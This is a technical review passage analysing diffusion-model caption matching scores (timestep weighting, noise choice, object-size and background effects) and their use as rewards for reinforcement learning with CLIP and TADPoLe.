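Jeong and colleagues illustrated the role of the noise level with a picture of a parking meter and a teddy bear generated by Stable Diffusion 2.0. They added noise to the picture, then had Stable Diffusion 3 medium remove it in 20 steps, guided by either a right or a wrong caption. (For this model, t runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise.) At t = 0.1, the result was nearly the same with either caption, because the objects were still clearly visible and the model didn't need the text. At t = 0.96, the caption had a strong effect, but the model replaced the original picture with a new one. Between about 0.73 and 0.93, the model changed the picture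 to fit the caption but kept the original layout. At these levels, the caption can conflict with what remains of the image, and a matching score has to detect that conflict.

The arithmetic of the denoising error also explains why very heavy noise contributes little. Since the noisy copy is (1 − t) · x + t · ε, any error in the network's guess at the clean image, x̂, leads to a fixed error in its guess at the noise, ε̂:

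‖ε − ε̂‖² = ((1 − t) / t)² · ‖x − x̂‖²

The factor in front is 1 at t = 0.5, 1/16 at t = 0.8 and 1/576 at t = 0.96. At t = 0.96, the denoising error hardly changes even if a wrong caption makes the network predict a completely different scene. At t = 0.8, a wrongly predicted scene still changes the error noticeably, but in a sum with equal weights, random differences from lighter noise can hide that change.

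Jeong and colleagues also measured accuracy at each noise level separately. When Stable Diffusion 3 medium matched captions to images generated by version 2.0, its accuracy was zero at more than half of the levels. In the reverse test, version 2.0's accuracy was above zero at every level. The effect was strongest in object recognition, where guessing among 80 captions succeeds about 1% of the time, so the useless levels mostly add random variation to the average.

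### Learning the weights from labelled examples

If some noise levels are informative and others are not, the score should count them differently. With one fixed noise pattern ε_j for each timestep t_j, the weighted score is

s(C, x) = −Σ_j w_j ‖ε_j − ε_θ(x_{t_j}, t_j, C)‖²

Weighting all noise levels equally gives the ordinary diffusion classifier. As an invented example, suppose the wrong caption's error minus the right caption's is −0.006 at light noise, 0.004 at medium noise and 0.001 at heavy noise. The sum is −0.001, so the classifier chooses the wrong caption. If light noise has a weight of 0.2 and the other levels a weight of 1, the sum is 0.0038 and the classifier chooses the right caption.

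Jeong and colleagues learned the weights from examples with known right captions. They used 5% of each benchmark to fit the weights, another 5% for validation and the rest for testing. With so few examples, 100 separate weights would fit accidents of the data, so they made the weight a smooth function of the timestep:

w_t = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³

This leaves four weights to learn. The diffusion model does not change and has to compute its errors only once. Fitting the weights then takes less than a minute for datasets of under 1,000 examples.

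Stable Diffusion 3 medium rose from 63% to 98% on CLEVR colour binding, where guessing gives 50%, and from 30% to 42% on What'sUp A, where guessing gives 25%. It did better than both older models on the benchmarks in this test, with or without new weights for them. The next table lists the gains in percentage points. (COCO QA and VG QA are sets of position captions for photographs.)

| Task | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3 medium |
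|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR colour binding | 9 | 8 | 35 |
| CLEVR spatial | −3 | 2 | 16 |
| What'sUp A | −1 | 4 | 12 |
| What'sUp B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| COCO QA | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| VG QA | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| SPEC, count | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The 98% result shows that the model's noise predictions contain the information needed to bind colours in these scenes, and that equal weighting obscures it. The weighting function has only four adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have supplied the answers itself. But the method as described does not keep the weights positive. A negative weight would count a higher denoising error in a caption's favour, which could turn a consistent mistake at some noise level into a correct answer. Such a gain would be specific to the benchmark's scenes. Jeong and colleagues report that the learned weighting curves differ greatly between tasks and models, so weights from one task cannot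 be expected to work on another.

Learning the weights also requires labelled examples from the setting where the score will be used, so the score is no longer zero-shot. For the stacked cubes, this would mean collecting and labelling images of correct and incorrect stacks from the robot's camera. The fair comparison is then with a contrastive model that has also been adjusted with training data. Koishigarina and colleagues brought CLIP to 95% on CLEVR scenes with a learned matrix. The two results come from different tests with different amounts of training data, but they give no reason to think that the reweighted diffusion model is much better at binding colours than a corrected CLIP.

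In a separate experiment on Self-Bench, Jeong and colleagues fitted the weights on all the cross-domain pictures and reported accuracy on those same pictures as an upper bound. Stable Diffusion 3 medium rose from 33% to 95% on position and from 41% to 73% on two objects. The fit used all 100 separate weights, but the correct sets contain only 25 position pictures from the other two models. If the fit used those sets, as most of the study does, the 95% would be very weak evidence about position.

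Jeong and colleagues argue that reweighting helps by reducing the domain gap, the difference between the images a model generates and those it is tested on. To measure this gap, they generated images with each model from a benchmark's captions, then compared the average CLIP vectors of 50 generated and 50 original images. For Stable Diffusion 3 medium, the distance was generally larger on the benchmarks where reweighting helped more. This pattern rests on only seven benchmarks, and the two with the largest distances are both CLEVR tasks. The older models have similar distances on CLEVR (5.6 for version 1.5 on both tasks, compared with 4.9 and 5.0 for version 3 medium), but reweighting helped them much less. So an unfamiliar image style is not enough to make reweighting useful, and something about version 3 medium also matters, perhaps its training data or its sensitivity to the noise level.

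### Remedies that did not work

Changing the caption to fit the image style had little effect. Jeong and colleagues trained the vector of an artificial word to represent a benchmark's look, until the model could reconstruct the images from "a clear photo in the style of" that word. Adding the word to every caption changed Stable Diffusion 3 medium's accuracy from 26.5% to 29.3% on What'sUp A and from 59.1% to 57.1% on CLEVR colour binding.

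A fixed weighting would need no labelled examples. Clark and Jaini's formula, exp(−7t), gives a weight of about 0.50 at t = 0.1, 0.03 at t = 0.5 and 0.002 at t = 0.9. It made Stable Diffusion 3 medium less accurate than equal weights did on eight of nine tasks. The exception was CLEVR colour binding, where accuracy rose from 60% to 75%. This is surprising, because the formula gives almost no weight to the levels between 0.73 and 0.93, which looked most useful in the parking-meter picture. Using only the noisier half of the levels lowered accuracy slightly on the same task, so the lighter noise levels seem to be the useful ones for colour binding in these scenes. In counting, using the noisier half raised accuracy on version 2.0's pictures from 57% to 66%, though learned weights reached 72%. On What'sUp A it made almost no difference (30% and 31%). No single range, including the heavy noise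 that Fathi and colleagues used for attributes, is therefore a safe default.

The weights from Stable Diffusion 3's training, which draws noise levels from a logit-normal distribution favouring the middle of the range, did worst. Their cross-domain accuracy on position and counting was at most 11%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests a systematic error, possibly in the code, so the result is weak evidence against the weights themselves.

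Jeong and colleagues conclude that distillation harms matching, but their table shows the opposite, probably because its column labels are swapped. The table compares Stable Diffusion 3 medium with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a distilled model that can generate an image in as few as four steps. In the column labeled Stable Diffusion 3, the model scores 40% on position and 43% on two objects for its own images, but in their resolution test it scores 71% and 92% at the same reduced resolution. The scores in the column labeled as the distilled model, 68% and 75%, are closer to those results. If the labels are swapped, the distilled model does match worse, plausibly because a model trained to finish in four steps has less need for accurate noise predictions at all the levels in between. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of distillation, though, because the two models also differ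 in size and version.

### Choosing the noise itself

A score also depends on the random noise pattern used, and averaging over many patterns is slow, so Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, looked for a single good pattern. They reason that noise is useful when it hides the parts of an image that distinguish the categories, because the caption helps restore those parts only when they are hidden. The pattern should therefore match the dataset in frequency, hiding coarse shapes if the categories differ in shape and fine detail if they differ in texture. It should also match each image in space, hiding the object more than the background.

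Wang and Chen's method, NoOp, starts with a random pattern, and a small additional network adds a correction to it for each image. Training on 1 to 16 labelled images per category adjusts both the pattern and the network so that the right category gets the lowest denoising error. Because the errors for different categories are so close that the training signal almost vanishes, Wang and Chen first rescale the errors by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

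All tests in the main comparison use the same noise level, t = 500 out of 1,000. On ImageNet, accuracy was 17.3% with one random noise pattern and 25.9% when averaged over five. A single pattern learned from four labelled images per category reached 26.3%, and one learned from 16 reached 29.1%. The 16-image version took 37 hours on 32 graphics cards, including training, and the five-pattern average took 153 hours.

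However, the baseline is weak. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 40% with a random noise pattern and 47% with a learned one. Krojer and colleagues got 80% on such photographs from version 2.1, using 250 draws per image and caption. So a learned pattern improves a score that takes little compute, but it doesn't replace averaging over many draws and noise levels. In Wang and Chen's own tests on CIFAR-10, averaging over five noise levels also added about 12 points, even after they had optimised the noise.

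The evidence for frequency matching is fairly direct. A pattern trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes differ mainly in shape, shifted towards lower frequencies, and one trained on textures shifted towards higher ones. A pattern learned on ImageNet also did better than five random ones on six of eight other datasets, averaging 37.7% compared with 34.8%. It did almost seven points worse on CIFAR-10, so a learned pattern, like learned weights, does not suit every kind of image.

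Wang and Chen tested categories of objects and textures, not hard negatives. For the stacked cubes, a useful noise pattern would have to hide which colour is on top but leave the two cubes visible. The arrangement of large objects is coarse information, so by their argument low-frequency noise would suit this case, but this is a guess. The method also needs labelled examples, and because it chooses the noise to improve classification, its score no longer estimates the probability of the image.

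Wang and Chen also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version fine-tuned to denoise along a straight line between image and noise, as Stable Diffusion 3 medium was trained to do. With a single random noise pattern, the fine-tuned model scored 70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for the original, and 56% on the pet photographs, compared with 40%. Straight-line training is therefore unlikely to be why Stable Diffusion 3 medium matches poorly.

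Later methods also try to choose noise levels more carefully. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) gives each class its own window of timesteps and weights each timestep within that window. One of its weightings is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, which favours heavy noise, whereas Clark and Jaini's formula favours light noise. *Frequency-Enhanced Diffusion Models* (2026) classifies human movements from skeleton data with one fixed noise pattern and one timestep, which was chosen from validation results and kept for three datasets. A single setting may therefore be enough in a narrow field.

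Other work does not assume that one weight per timestep suits the whole image. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (2026), which divides images into labelled regions, finds that the meaning of different parts of an image emerges at different noise levels, so it selects the timestep adaptively. It uses the network's internal features rather than its denoising error, but matching scores might also need different noise levels for different objects, such as a small cube and a large table. A survey, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), describes MDC, a variant of the diffusion classifier that uses a soft mask to give more weight to errors on the main object, which are more informative about its class than errors in the background.

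## How object size and background sway the score

The denoising error is a sum over the whole picture, so large regions count more than small ones. On Stable Diffusion's 64 × 64 grid, which has 4,096 cells, a table that fills half the picture contributes 2,048 terms to the sum and a cup might contribute 80, even if the caption is mostly about the cup.

This would do no harm if the captions being compared differed only in their effect on the cup. A cell with the same error under both captions cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The choice therefore depends on the sum

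E(wrong) − E(right) = Σ_cup Δ_i + Σ_rest Δ_i

where Δ_i is how much higher the error in cell i is with the wrong caption. The classifier chooses correctly when this sum is positive.

Suppose the wrong caption misplaces the cup, which raises the error by 0.2 in each of the cup's 80 cells and adds 16 in total (the figures are invented). The network uses the caption at every position, so a different caption also shifts its predictions slightly everywhere else. If the wrong caption lowers the error by 0.005 in each of the other 4,016 cells, perhaps because its wording is more typical of kitchens, that subtracts about 20. The sum is about −4, so the classifier picks the wrong caption, even though the effect per cell is forty times as strong on the cup. If the cup covered 200 cells, the sum would be 40 − 19.5 = 20.5, and the classifier would pick the right caption.

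In counting, a small region makes the difference between captions hard to detect among random variation, so more noise draws should help. More draws would not remove the shift in the background, because its average does not depend on the number of draws.

### Large objects and small ones

To test the effect of size, Fathi and colleagues used the ComCo scenes in ASOB-Bench. Each scene has two to five objects, one of them noticeably larger than the others. The right caption lists the objects and the wrong caption replaces one of them, so guessing gives 50%. There are two scenarios:

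- In Scenario 1, the right caption names the largest object first, and the wrong caption replaces that object.
- In Scenario 2, the right caption names the largest object last, and the wrong caption replaces a smaller one.

| Model | Scenario 1 (%) | Scenario 2 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier (Stable Diffusion 2) | 95.3 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 22.9 |

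The diffusion classifier is almost always right when the large object changes, but not far above chance when a small one does. Both cases require only detecting that an object in the caption is missing from the picture, with no need to understand binding or relations.

The 58.5% could arise in two ways. The background shift could reverse the ranking in many scenes, as in the cup example, or the small object's signal could be too weak to detect with the 50 noise draws Fathi and colleagues used. Repeating Scenario 2 with several hundred draws would help distinguish the two, since more draws should reduce only the second problem.

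### Area or word order

The scenarios differ in the size of the replaced object and the order of the caption. Fathi and colleagues attribute the effect to size, citing where the error falls in the image as evidence.

For the right captions, the ratio of the error on the largest object to the average error on the others followed nearly the same curve across noise levels whether the caption named the largest object first or last. For the wrong captions, the ratio of the error on the replaced object to the average error on the others was above 1 when the replaced object was the large one and below 1 when it was small.

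The first result is reasonable evidence that the order of the caption doesn't change how the error is distributed. The second is weaker, because the total error in a region grows with its area, so a large object would usually have the higher total whichever object the caption got wrong. Both ratios also describe the error under a single caption, but the choice between two captions depends on the difference in their errors.

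A direct test would separate size from order by adding the two missing combinations. In one, the caption names the large object first but replaces a small one. In the other, the caption names the large object last and replaces it. If area is the cause, accuracy should depend only on whether the caption replaces the large object or a small one.

OpenCLIP's results are a reason to run that test, because it loses 23 points in Scenario 2 even though it doesn't add up errors over cells. Abbasi and colleagues, who created these scenes and scenarios, found that CLIP's image encoder favours large objects and its text encoder favours objects named early. Stable Diffusion 2 has the same text encoder as OpenCLIP, so some of its loss may come from that encoder. Area is still the most likely reason the diffusion classifier does worse than OpenCLIP.

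### Changed backgrounds

To test the effect of backgrounds, Fathi and colleagues used 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-B supplies each photograph in its original form and in four versions with the same object but a different background. Two versions have a background generated from the class name or an automatic caption, and the other two have a background with a conflicting colour or texture. Fathi and colleagues added a sixth version with the background removed. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

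| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Generated from a caption | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Altered colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Altered texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| Removed | 81.3 | 97.1 |

When the texture changes, the diffusion classifier drops 19 points and OpenCLIP drops 7. Fathi and colleagues report that OpenCLIP drops about 2 points, but their table shows drops of 5.5 for colour and 7.4 for texture.

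The difference between the models also depends on how one measures it. Altered texture multiplies the diffusion classifier's error rate by about 3.2, from 8.6% to 27.6%, and OpenCLIP's by about 4, from 2.5% to 9.9%. By this relative measure, the diffusion classifier is no more sensitive than OpenCLIP, and it does worse on altered backgrounds partly because its error rate is higher to begin with.

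Removing the background shows a clearer difference between the models. OpenCLIP is practically as accurate without a background, but the diffusion classifier's error rate more than doubles. The diffusion classifier may rely on the surroundings to recognise the object. But a cut-out object on an empty background is also an unusual picture, and diffusion classifiers often do badly on images unlike those they generate. Backgrounds generated from the class name give better evidence that surroundings matter, since they raised accuracy by more than five points while the object stayed the same.

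Fathi and colleagues also divided the error on the object by the error on the background. The ratio was between 0.40 and 0.50 for ordinary backgrounds and between 0.25 and 0.35 for altered colours and textures, and it stayed below 1 at every noise level. They conclude that the background dominates the decision, but the ratio alone can't establish this. If it compares total errors, an object that fills a third of the picture would have a ratio of 0.5 even if every cell had the same error. A busy texture is also harder to denoise than a plain wall under any caption, and the part of the error that doesn't depend on the caption cancels when captions are compared. Testing their conclusion would require mapping how the error changes from one class name to another.

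Other evidence suggests that summing error over the whole image doesn't necessarily make a classifier depend on the background. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained diffusion models from scratch on labelled images and used them as diffusion classifiers. One dataset was Waterbirds, in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. On the group of pictures where each model did worst, the diffusion model's accuracy was 79.4% and a conventional classifier's was 32.2%. They argue that a conventional classifier can stop learning once the background gives the answer for most pictures, while a generative model has to learn the bird as well.

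These models learned from class labels for a single task, so their success doesn't carry over to Stable Diffusion with captions. But their success counts against the claim by Fathi and colleagues that scoring by denoising error inherently depends on the background. The associations a network has learned between an object and its surroundings also seem to matter.

### The same tests on Stable Diffusion 3

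Fathi and colleagues repeated some of the tests on Stable Diffusion 3. Accuracy fell from 75.6% in Scenario 1 to 48.2% in Scenario 2. On the photographs, it fell from 42.1% with the original background to 26.7% with altered texture. Both effects therefore occur in two quite different networks.

The replication is hard to interpret beyond that. Stable Diffusion 3 misclassified 58% of the unaltered photographs, so the altered background did not cause most of its errors. Its 48.2% in Scenario 2 is about what guessing would give, so the result could reflect either a strong bias towards large objects or a failure to recognise small ones. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and also that the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the architecture. Jeong and colleagues found that learned timestep weights greatly improved Stable Diffusion 3 medium on some tasks, so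 the size and background tests might also come out differently with other weights.

### Scoring only part of the picture

If unrelated cells can outvote the relevant ones, the obvious remedy is to leave them out:

s_M(C, x) = −Σ_i m_i · e_i(C)

Here e_i(C) is the denoising error in cell i, averaged over noise draws, and m_i is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 outside it. In the cup example, a region of 400 cells that includes the cup gives 16 − 320 × 0.005 = 14.4, so the right caption gets the better score.

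The region has to be the same for every caption, or the scores will come from different parts of the picture. It also has to contain every object in the relation the caption describes, which for the stacked cubes means both cubes. Taking the region from the network's attention is risky, because the attention for "carrot" moved to the eggplant when the caption was "a purple carrot". A region chosen that way would contain the eggplant, which makes the wrong caption look right.

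Restricting the sum also leaves the background in the network's input, where it can still influence the predictions for the object. In *VGDiffZero*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested something close to removing the background from the input. Their task was to find the object that a phrase describes. An object detector proposed boxes, and for each box they made two pictures, one with everything outside the box masked and one cropped to the box. They added noise to both, measured Stable Diffusion 2.1's denoising error with the phrase as the caption, and chose the box with the lowest total error. On RefCOCO, a standard dataset, this found the right object 28.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for a random box. Masking alone reached 27.2% and cropping alone 26.0%.

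Choosing a box by the error of its isolated region works better than choosing one at random, so the error carries some information about what is in the region. Accuracy may be low partly because the method compares different pictures, and some pictures are easier to denoise than others. A small box leaves the masked picture mostly blank, and a blank area has a low error with any phrase. Subtracting the error without a caption might have reduced this problem, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

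Other work limits the error to a region for different purposes:

- *DiFiC* (2024) uses attention to find the main object and computes the diffusion loss only there, so that it can sort unlabelled images into groups without the background interfering.
- *LAW & ORDER* (2026) finds that equal weighting makes medical image generators favour the background over lesions, and corrects this with learned weights during training.

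Neither of these methods chooses between captions that differ in a small object or a relation, and neither does MDC with its soft mask. Scoring hard negatives on only part of the image therefore appears to be untested. ComCo would be a suitable dataset for this because its scenes are controlled, which would allow a comparison between scores summed over the whole image and scores summed over the objects alone.

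### Subtracting the error without a caption

Subtracting the unconditional error cannot fix either ASOB-Bench failure, because it never changes which caption is chosen for an image. It can help when the caption is fixed and the images vary, but it does not remove any effect that the caption itself has on the background. No study seems to have measured how well it works when only the background or an object's size changes.

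The second score of Kong and colleagues, the squared distance between the predictions with and without a caption, by contrast gives very little weight to small shifts spread over a large area. If each cell is treated as a single number, for simplicity, and its prediction without a caption is off by 0.5, then lowering its squared error by 0.005 requires moving the prediction by only 0.005, while raising it by 0.2 requires moving the prediction by about 0.17. The squared movements add up to about 0.1 over the 4,016 background cells and 2.3 over the cup's 80.

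But this score rises with any change in the prediction, good or bad, so it might protect against large backgrounds and still give the wrong caption the higher score. Kong and colleagues show that both of their scores split into a value for each position, so either could be summed over a chosen region. They used these values to locate words in pictures and tested whole-image scores on ARO, which doesn't control for object size or background.

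### Attention scores

An attention score doesn't sum errors, but object area can still affect it. *Discffusion* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2023) combines attention values a_i using LogSumExp, (1/λ) · log Σ exp(λ · a_i), where λ sets how strongly the highest values dominate. The default is λ = 1, which behaves much like a sum if attention values lie between 0 and 1. For example, on a 16 × 16 map with a value of 0.1 everywhere, raising 5 positions to 0.9 increases the score by 0.024, and raising 50 positions increases it by 0.215, so an object ten times as large adds about nine times as much. A larger λ would reduce this difference.

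He et al. hid the described objects in 300 pictures and had the model, after some further training, choose among ten descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 43.6%, which they take as a sign that it uses the key objects. But guessing would give 10%, so the model apparently still got much of the answer from the surroundings. The 43.6% figure is doubtful, though, because the right description was among the top five only 54.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

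After training on COCO, their text score on Winoground was 34.0%, against 26.8% for the diffusion classifier. Much of this lead is due to an unusually low baseline, since the other studies measured at least 32% for the classifier with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1.

Agarwal, Gwilliam and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Understanding via Stable Diffusion as a Task-Aware Feature Extractor*, tested a score based on Stable Diffusion's attention, without further training. Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 34.6% on MMVP and had a text score of 31.9% on Winoground, compared with 29.6% and 30.7% for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. DFN ViT-H/14, another contrastive model of the same size, did better than both, with 39.3% and 38.5%. In their example of people holding racquets on a court, attention fell more on the court at heavy noise and more precisely on the racquets at light noise. An attention score that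 includes heavy noise may therefore give the background considerable weight.

Neither Winoground nor MMVP varies object size and background separately, so it is unknown whether attention scores are less sensitive to them than the denoising error is. Running an attention score on ComCo and ImageNet-B with Stable Diffusion 2 would allow a direct comparison with the results of Fathi and colleagues.

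## Using a text prompt's score as a reward

The argument for using a matching score as a reward has three steps:

1. Given an image of the finished task, the score is higher for the caption that fits than for one that does not.
2. So, given the caption, the score is higher for the finished scene than for any other scene.
3. So an agent that learns to raise the score will finish the task.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. Stable Diffusion 3 medium matches positions better than CLIP on most benchmarks, but it chose the right caption for only 28% of the photographs in What'sUp A, where random guessing would get 25%. Even a model that always chose the right caption could fail as a reward, because neither of the other steps follows from the one before it.

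### From choosing captions to ranking scenes

Suppose a robot has to put a red cube on a blue cube, and a camera photographs the finished stack and the reversed one. A model gives these matching scores (the figures are invented):

| Caption | Finished stack | Reversed stack |
|---|---|---|
| a red cube on a blue cube | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| a blue cube on a red cube | −0.52 | −0.38 |

The model chooses the right caption for both photographs, so it passes the text score. But a reward uses only the first row, where the reversed stack scores higher. This could happen just because the reversed stack is easier to denoise, for instance if the gripper still covers part of the finished stack.

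On Winoground, Krojer and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was far worse at choosing the right image for a caption than the right caption for an image, even after correcting for image difficulty. A robot's camera may be a more favourable case, because the background is the same in every frame. The closest test is ImageCoDe's video frames, where a model has to find the described frame among ten similar ones. The raw denoising error identified the right frame 9% of the time and the corrected score 21%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

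Another correction would make better use of what these models can do. If C₁ is the goal caption and C₂ describes a wrong arrangement, the reward could be the difference between their scores:

D(I) = s(C₁, I) − s(C₂, I)

The part of the score that depends only on the image cancels in D, and the parts that depend only on the captions add the same amount to D for every scene. In the example, D is 0.02 for the finished stack and −0.02 for the reversed one, so the ranking is now correct. D always ranks a pair of scenes correctly when the model passes the text score on that pair, because D is then positive for the scene that matches C₁ and negative for the other. Even a model that favours C₁ for every image can rank the scenes correctly if it favours C₁ more strongly for the finished scene.

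Computing the difference between two captions' errors takes no more computation than subtracting the unconditional error. However, the designer has to write the wrong arrangements in advance, and two cubes side by side fit neither caption. Nobody seems to have tested this difference as a reward for arrangements.

### An agent that searches for mistakes

A benchmark tests the model on wrong scenes that are fixed in advance. A reinforcement learning agent instead tries thousands of behaviours and repeats those that earn a high reward, so it tends to end up in scenes that the model overrates.

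Suppose the score ranks the finished scene above any given wrong arrangement 60% of the time, and there are ten wrong arrangements. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one wrong arrangement outranks the finished scene is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99%. If the score is right 95% of the time, the chance is still 40% with ten wrong arrangements and above 99% with a hundred.

Independence is a strong assumption, because all ten comparisons involve the same finished scene. If that scene happens to score high, it wins most of them. If the eleven scores, rather than the ten comparisons, are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the 99% falls to about 85% and the 40% to about 25%. Errors are also correlated, because similar scenes get similar scores. A model whose score doesn't depend on which cube is on top could overrate every reversed stack in a room, and trying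 more of them would not change the result.

A score that ranks the correct scene highest can still lead an agent to build the wrong one, because agents usually maximise the total reward over an episode. Suppose each step earns 0.28 in the starting scene, 0.30 with the reversed stack and 0.31 with the correct one. In a 300-step episode, an agent that reaches the reversed stack after 50 steps earns 89.0 in total, but one that needs 150 steps to reach the correct stack earns only 88.5.

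### Rewards from CLIP

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP as its only source of reward. At each step, the reward was the cosine similarity between the camera image and a prompt such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts per task and counted an attempt as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

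The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. These are best-case results, because Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated only the training run with the highest CLIP reward out of four. They suspect that this body cannot stand on one leg because it has round feet. They attribute the failures with hands on hips and crossed arms to CLIP, because both poses look much like ordinary standing. These failures resemble errors of arrangement, since the right body is in the picture and only the arms are in the wrong place.

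The results also depended heavily on how realistic the simulation looked. The humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours and in 91% with more realistic ones. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, no agent learned until Rocamonde and colleagues drew the car and the hill with realistic textures. Diffusion classifiers also do worse on unfamiliar images.

Agents trained to kneel had a 100% success rate when the largest CLIP model provided the reward, and 0% with three smaller models, including OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Yet the agreement between CLIP's reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size. Measuring this agreement on stored images may therefore be a poor way to predict whether training will succeed.

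Rocamonde and colleagues also tried subtracting what the scene has in common with a neutral description. They took a baseline caption ("a humanoid robot") and moved the image vector part of the way onto the line through the two caption vectors:

R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

Here s is the image vector, g is the goal caption's vector, L is the line through g and the baseline's vector, and α sets how far s moves. With α = 0, R is the ordinary cosine similarity. Intermediate values of α brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels. For the cubes, a baseline such as "a red cube and a blue cube" would reduce the reward for the cubes merely being present, but it would not distinguish the correct stack from the reversed one if CLIP's vectors for the two stacking captions were nearly the same.

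CLIP rewards can also be too high when the agent has only partly carried out an instruction. According to *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), cosine similarity rewards incomplete tasks and steps done in the wrong order, and it confuses instructions that share words but lead to different results.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an off-the-shelf CLIP model to train one agent on thousands of language goals. That is evidence that the method scales to many goals, but not that it handles arrangements.

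### Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning

Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to compute the reward. Their method, TADPoLe, works as follows after each action:

1. Render the new scene as an image.
2. Add random noise to it, at a timestep between 400 and 500 out of 1,000.
3. Predict the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without.
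4. Compute the reward from the two predictions and the true noise.

With ε for the true noise, C for the prompt and ∅ for the empty caption, the reward has two terms:

r_align = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, C) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)‖²

r_rec = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖²

r = symlog(2000 · r_align) + symlog(200 · r_rec)

The function symlog(x) is ln(1 + x) for positive x and −ln(1 − x) for negative x, which compresses large values. The term r_rec is the corrected score of Krojer and colleagues, computed from a single noise draw. Like the second estimate of Kong and colleagues, r_align measures how far the prompt moves the prediction. It has ten times the weight of r_rec.

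The weights matter because r_align does not depend on whether the prompt improves the prediction. As an invented example, suppose that in the finished scene the prompt changes the prediction by 0.0002 in mean square and lowers the error by 0.0005. The reward is ln 1.4 + ln 1.1 = 0.43. In a wrong scene, the prompt changes the prediction by 0.0005 and raises the error by 0.001, so the reward is ln 2 − ln 1.2 = 0.51. The wrong scene gets the higher reward, although the prompt makes the model's prediction worse there.

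Luo and colleagues chose the weights based on how well a simulated humanoid stood and walked. When they swapped the weights, so that r_rec counted ten times as much, the humanoid still stood well but hardly walked. Weights chosen for one body's movements may not suit the arrangement of objects.

Using a single noise draw keeps the training time practical. Running the network twice for each of 2 million steps takes about 11 hours at 100 runs per second, roughly the speed Li and colleagues measured on their graphics card. Averaging over the 250 draws that Krojer and colleagues used would take almost four months. Some of the random variation should average out because the agent meets similar scenes many times, but a systematic preference for the wrong scene would not. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the random noise can lead to different behaviour in training runs with the same prompt.

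### Poses and movements

With the prompt "a person standing", the humanoid reached 254 points on the simulator's own measure of standing, compared with 247 for the CLIP reward and 288 for an agent trained on that measure directly. For poses without such a measure, Luo and colleagues showed one video per method to 25 people and asked whether it matched the prompt:

| Prompt | CLIP reward (% yes) | TADPoLe (% yes) |
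|---|---|---|
| a person in lotus position | 52 | 60 |
| a person doing splits | 64 | 84 |
| a person kneeling | 48 | 64 |
| a dog standing | 16 | 84 |

TADPoLe did better each time, but the difference in the first row is only two of 25 viewers. Its clearest advantage is on the dog. The CLIP result for kneeling conflicts with the 100% success rate that Rocamonde and colleagues measured using the same size of CLIP model. The two studies used different prompts, learning algorithms and ways of counting success, so a CLIP reward that works in one set-up may not work in another.

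To train a simulated humanoid to walk, Luo and colleagues used a video diffusion model, since a single frame can't show speed. The humanoid scored 146 points, compared with 26 when trained with a contrastive video model and 275 when trained on the simulator's own measure.

All these tasks involve one body, so they don't test whether the reward depends on which object is where. The prompts that come closest to testing this are "a person standing with hands above head" and "a person standing with hands on hips", which led to visibly different poses. This shows that the reward is sensitive to details of the prompt, but the two prompts use different words, so a model could separate them without using word order.

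### Robot tasks with a separate success signal

Luo and colleagues also tested TADPoLe on 12 tasks from Meta-World, a robot arm simulator. Here the agent received an extra reward whenever the simulator detected success. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over ten training runs, for agents that received only this reward and for agents that also received a text reward.

| Prompt | Success signal only | With CLIP | With TADPoLe |
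|---|---|---|---|
| opening a door | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| closing a door | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| opening a drawer | 75 | 10 | 45 |
| closing a drawer | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| opening a window | 94 | 10 | 74 |
| closing a window | 93 | 0 | 30 |
| pushing a white mug towards the coffee machine | 46 | 4 | 19 |
| pressing a button | 87 | 30 | 73 |
| pushing a soccer ball into the net | 13 | 5 | 25 |
| inserting a peg into the slot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
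| placing an object on the shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pulling a lever | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 50.6 | 20.8 | 42.2 |

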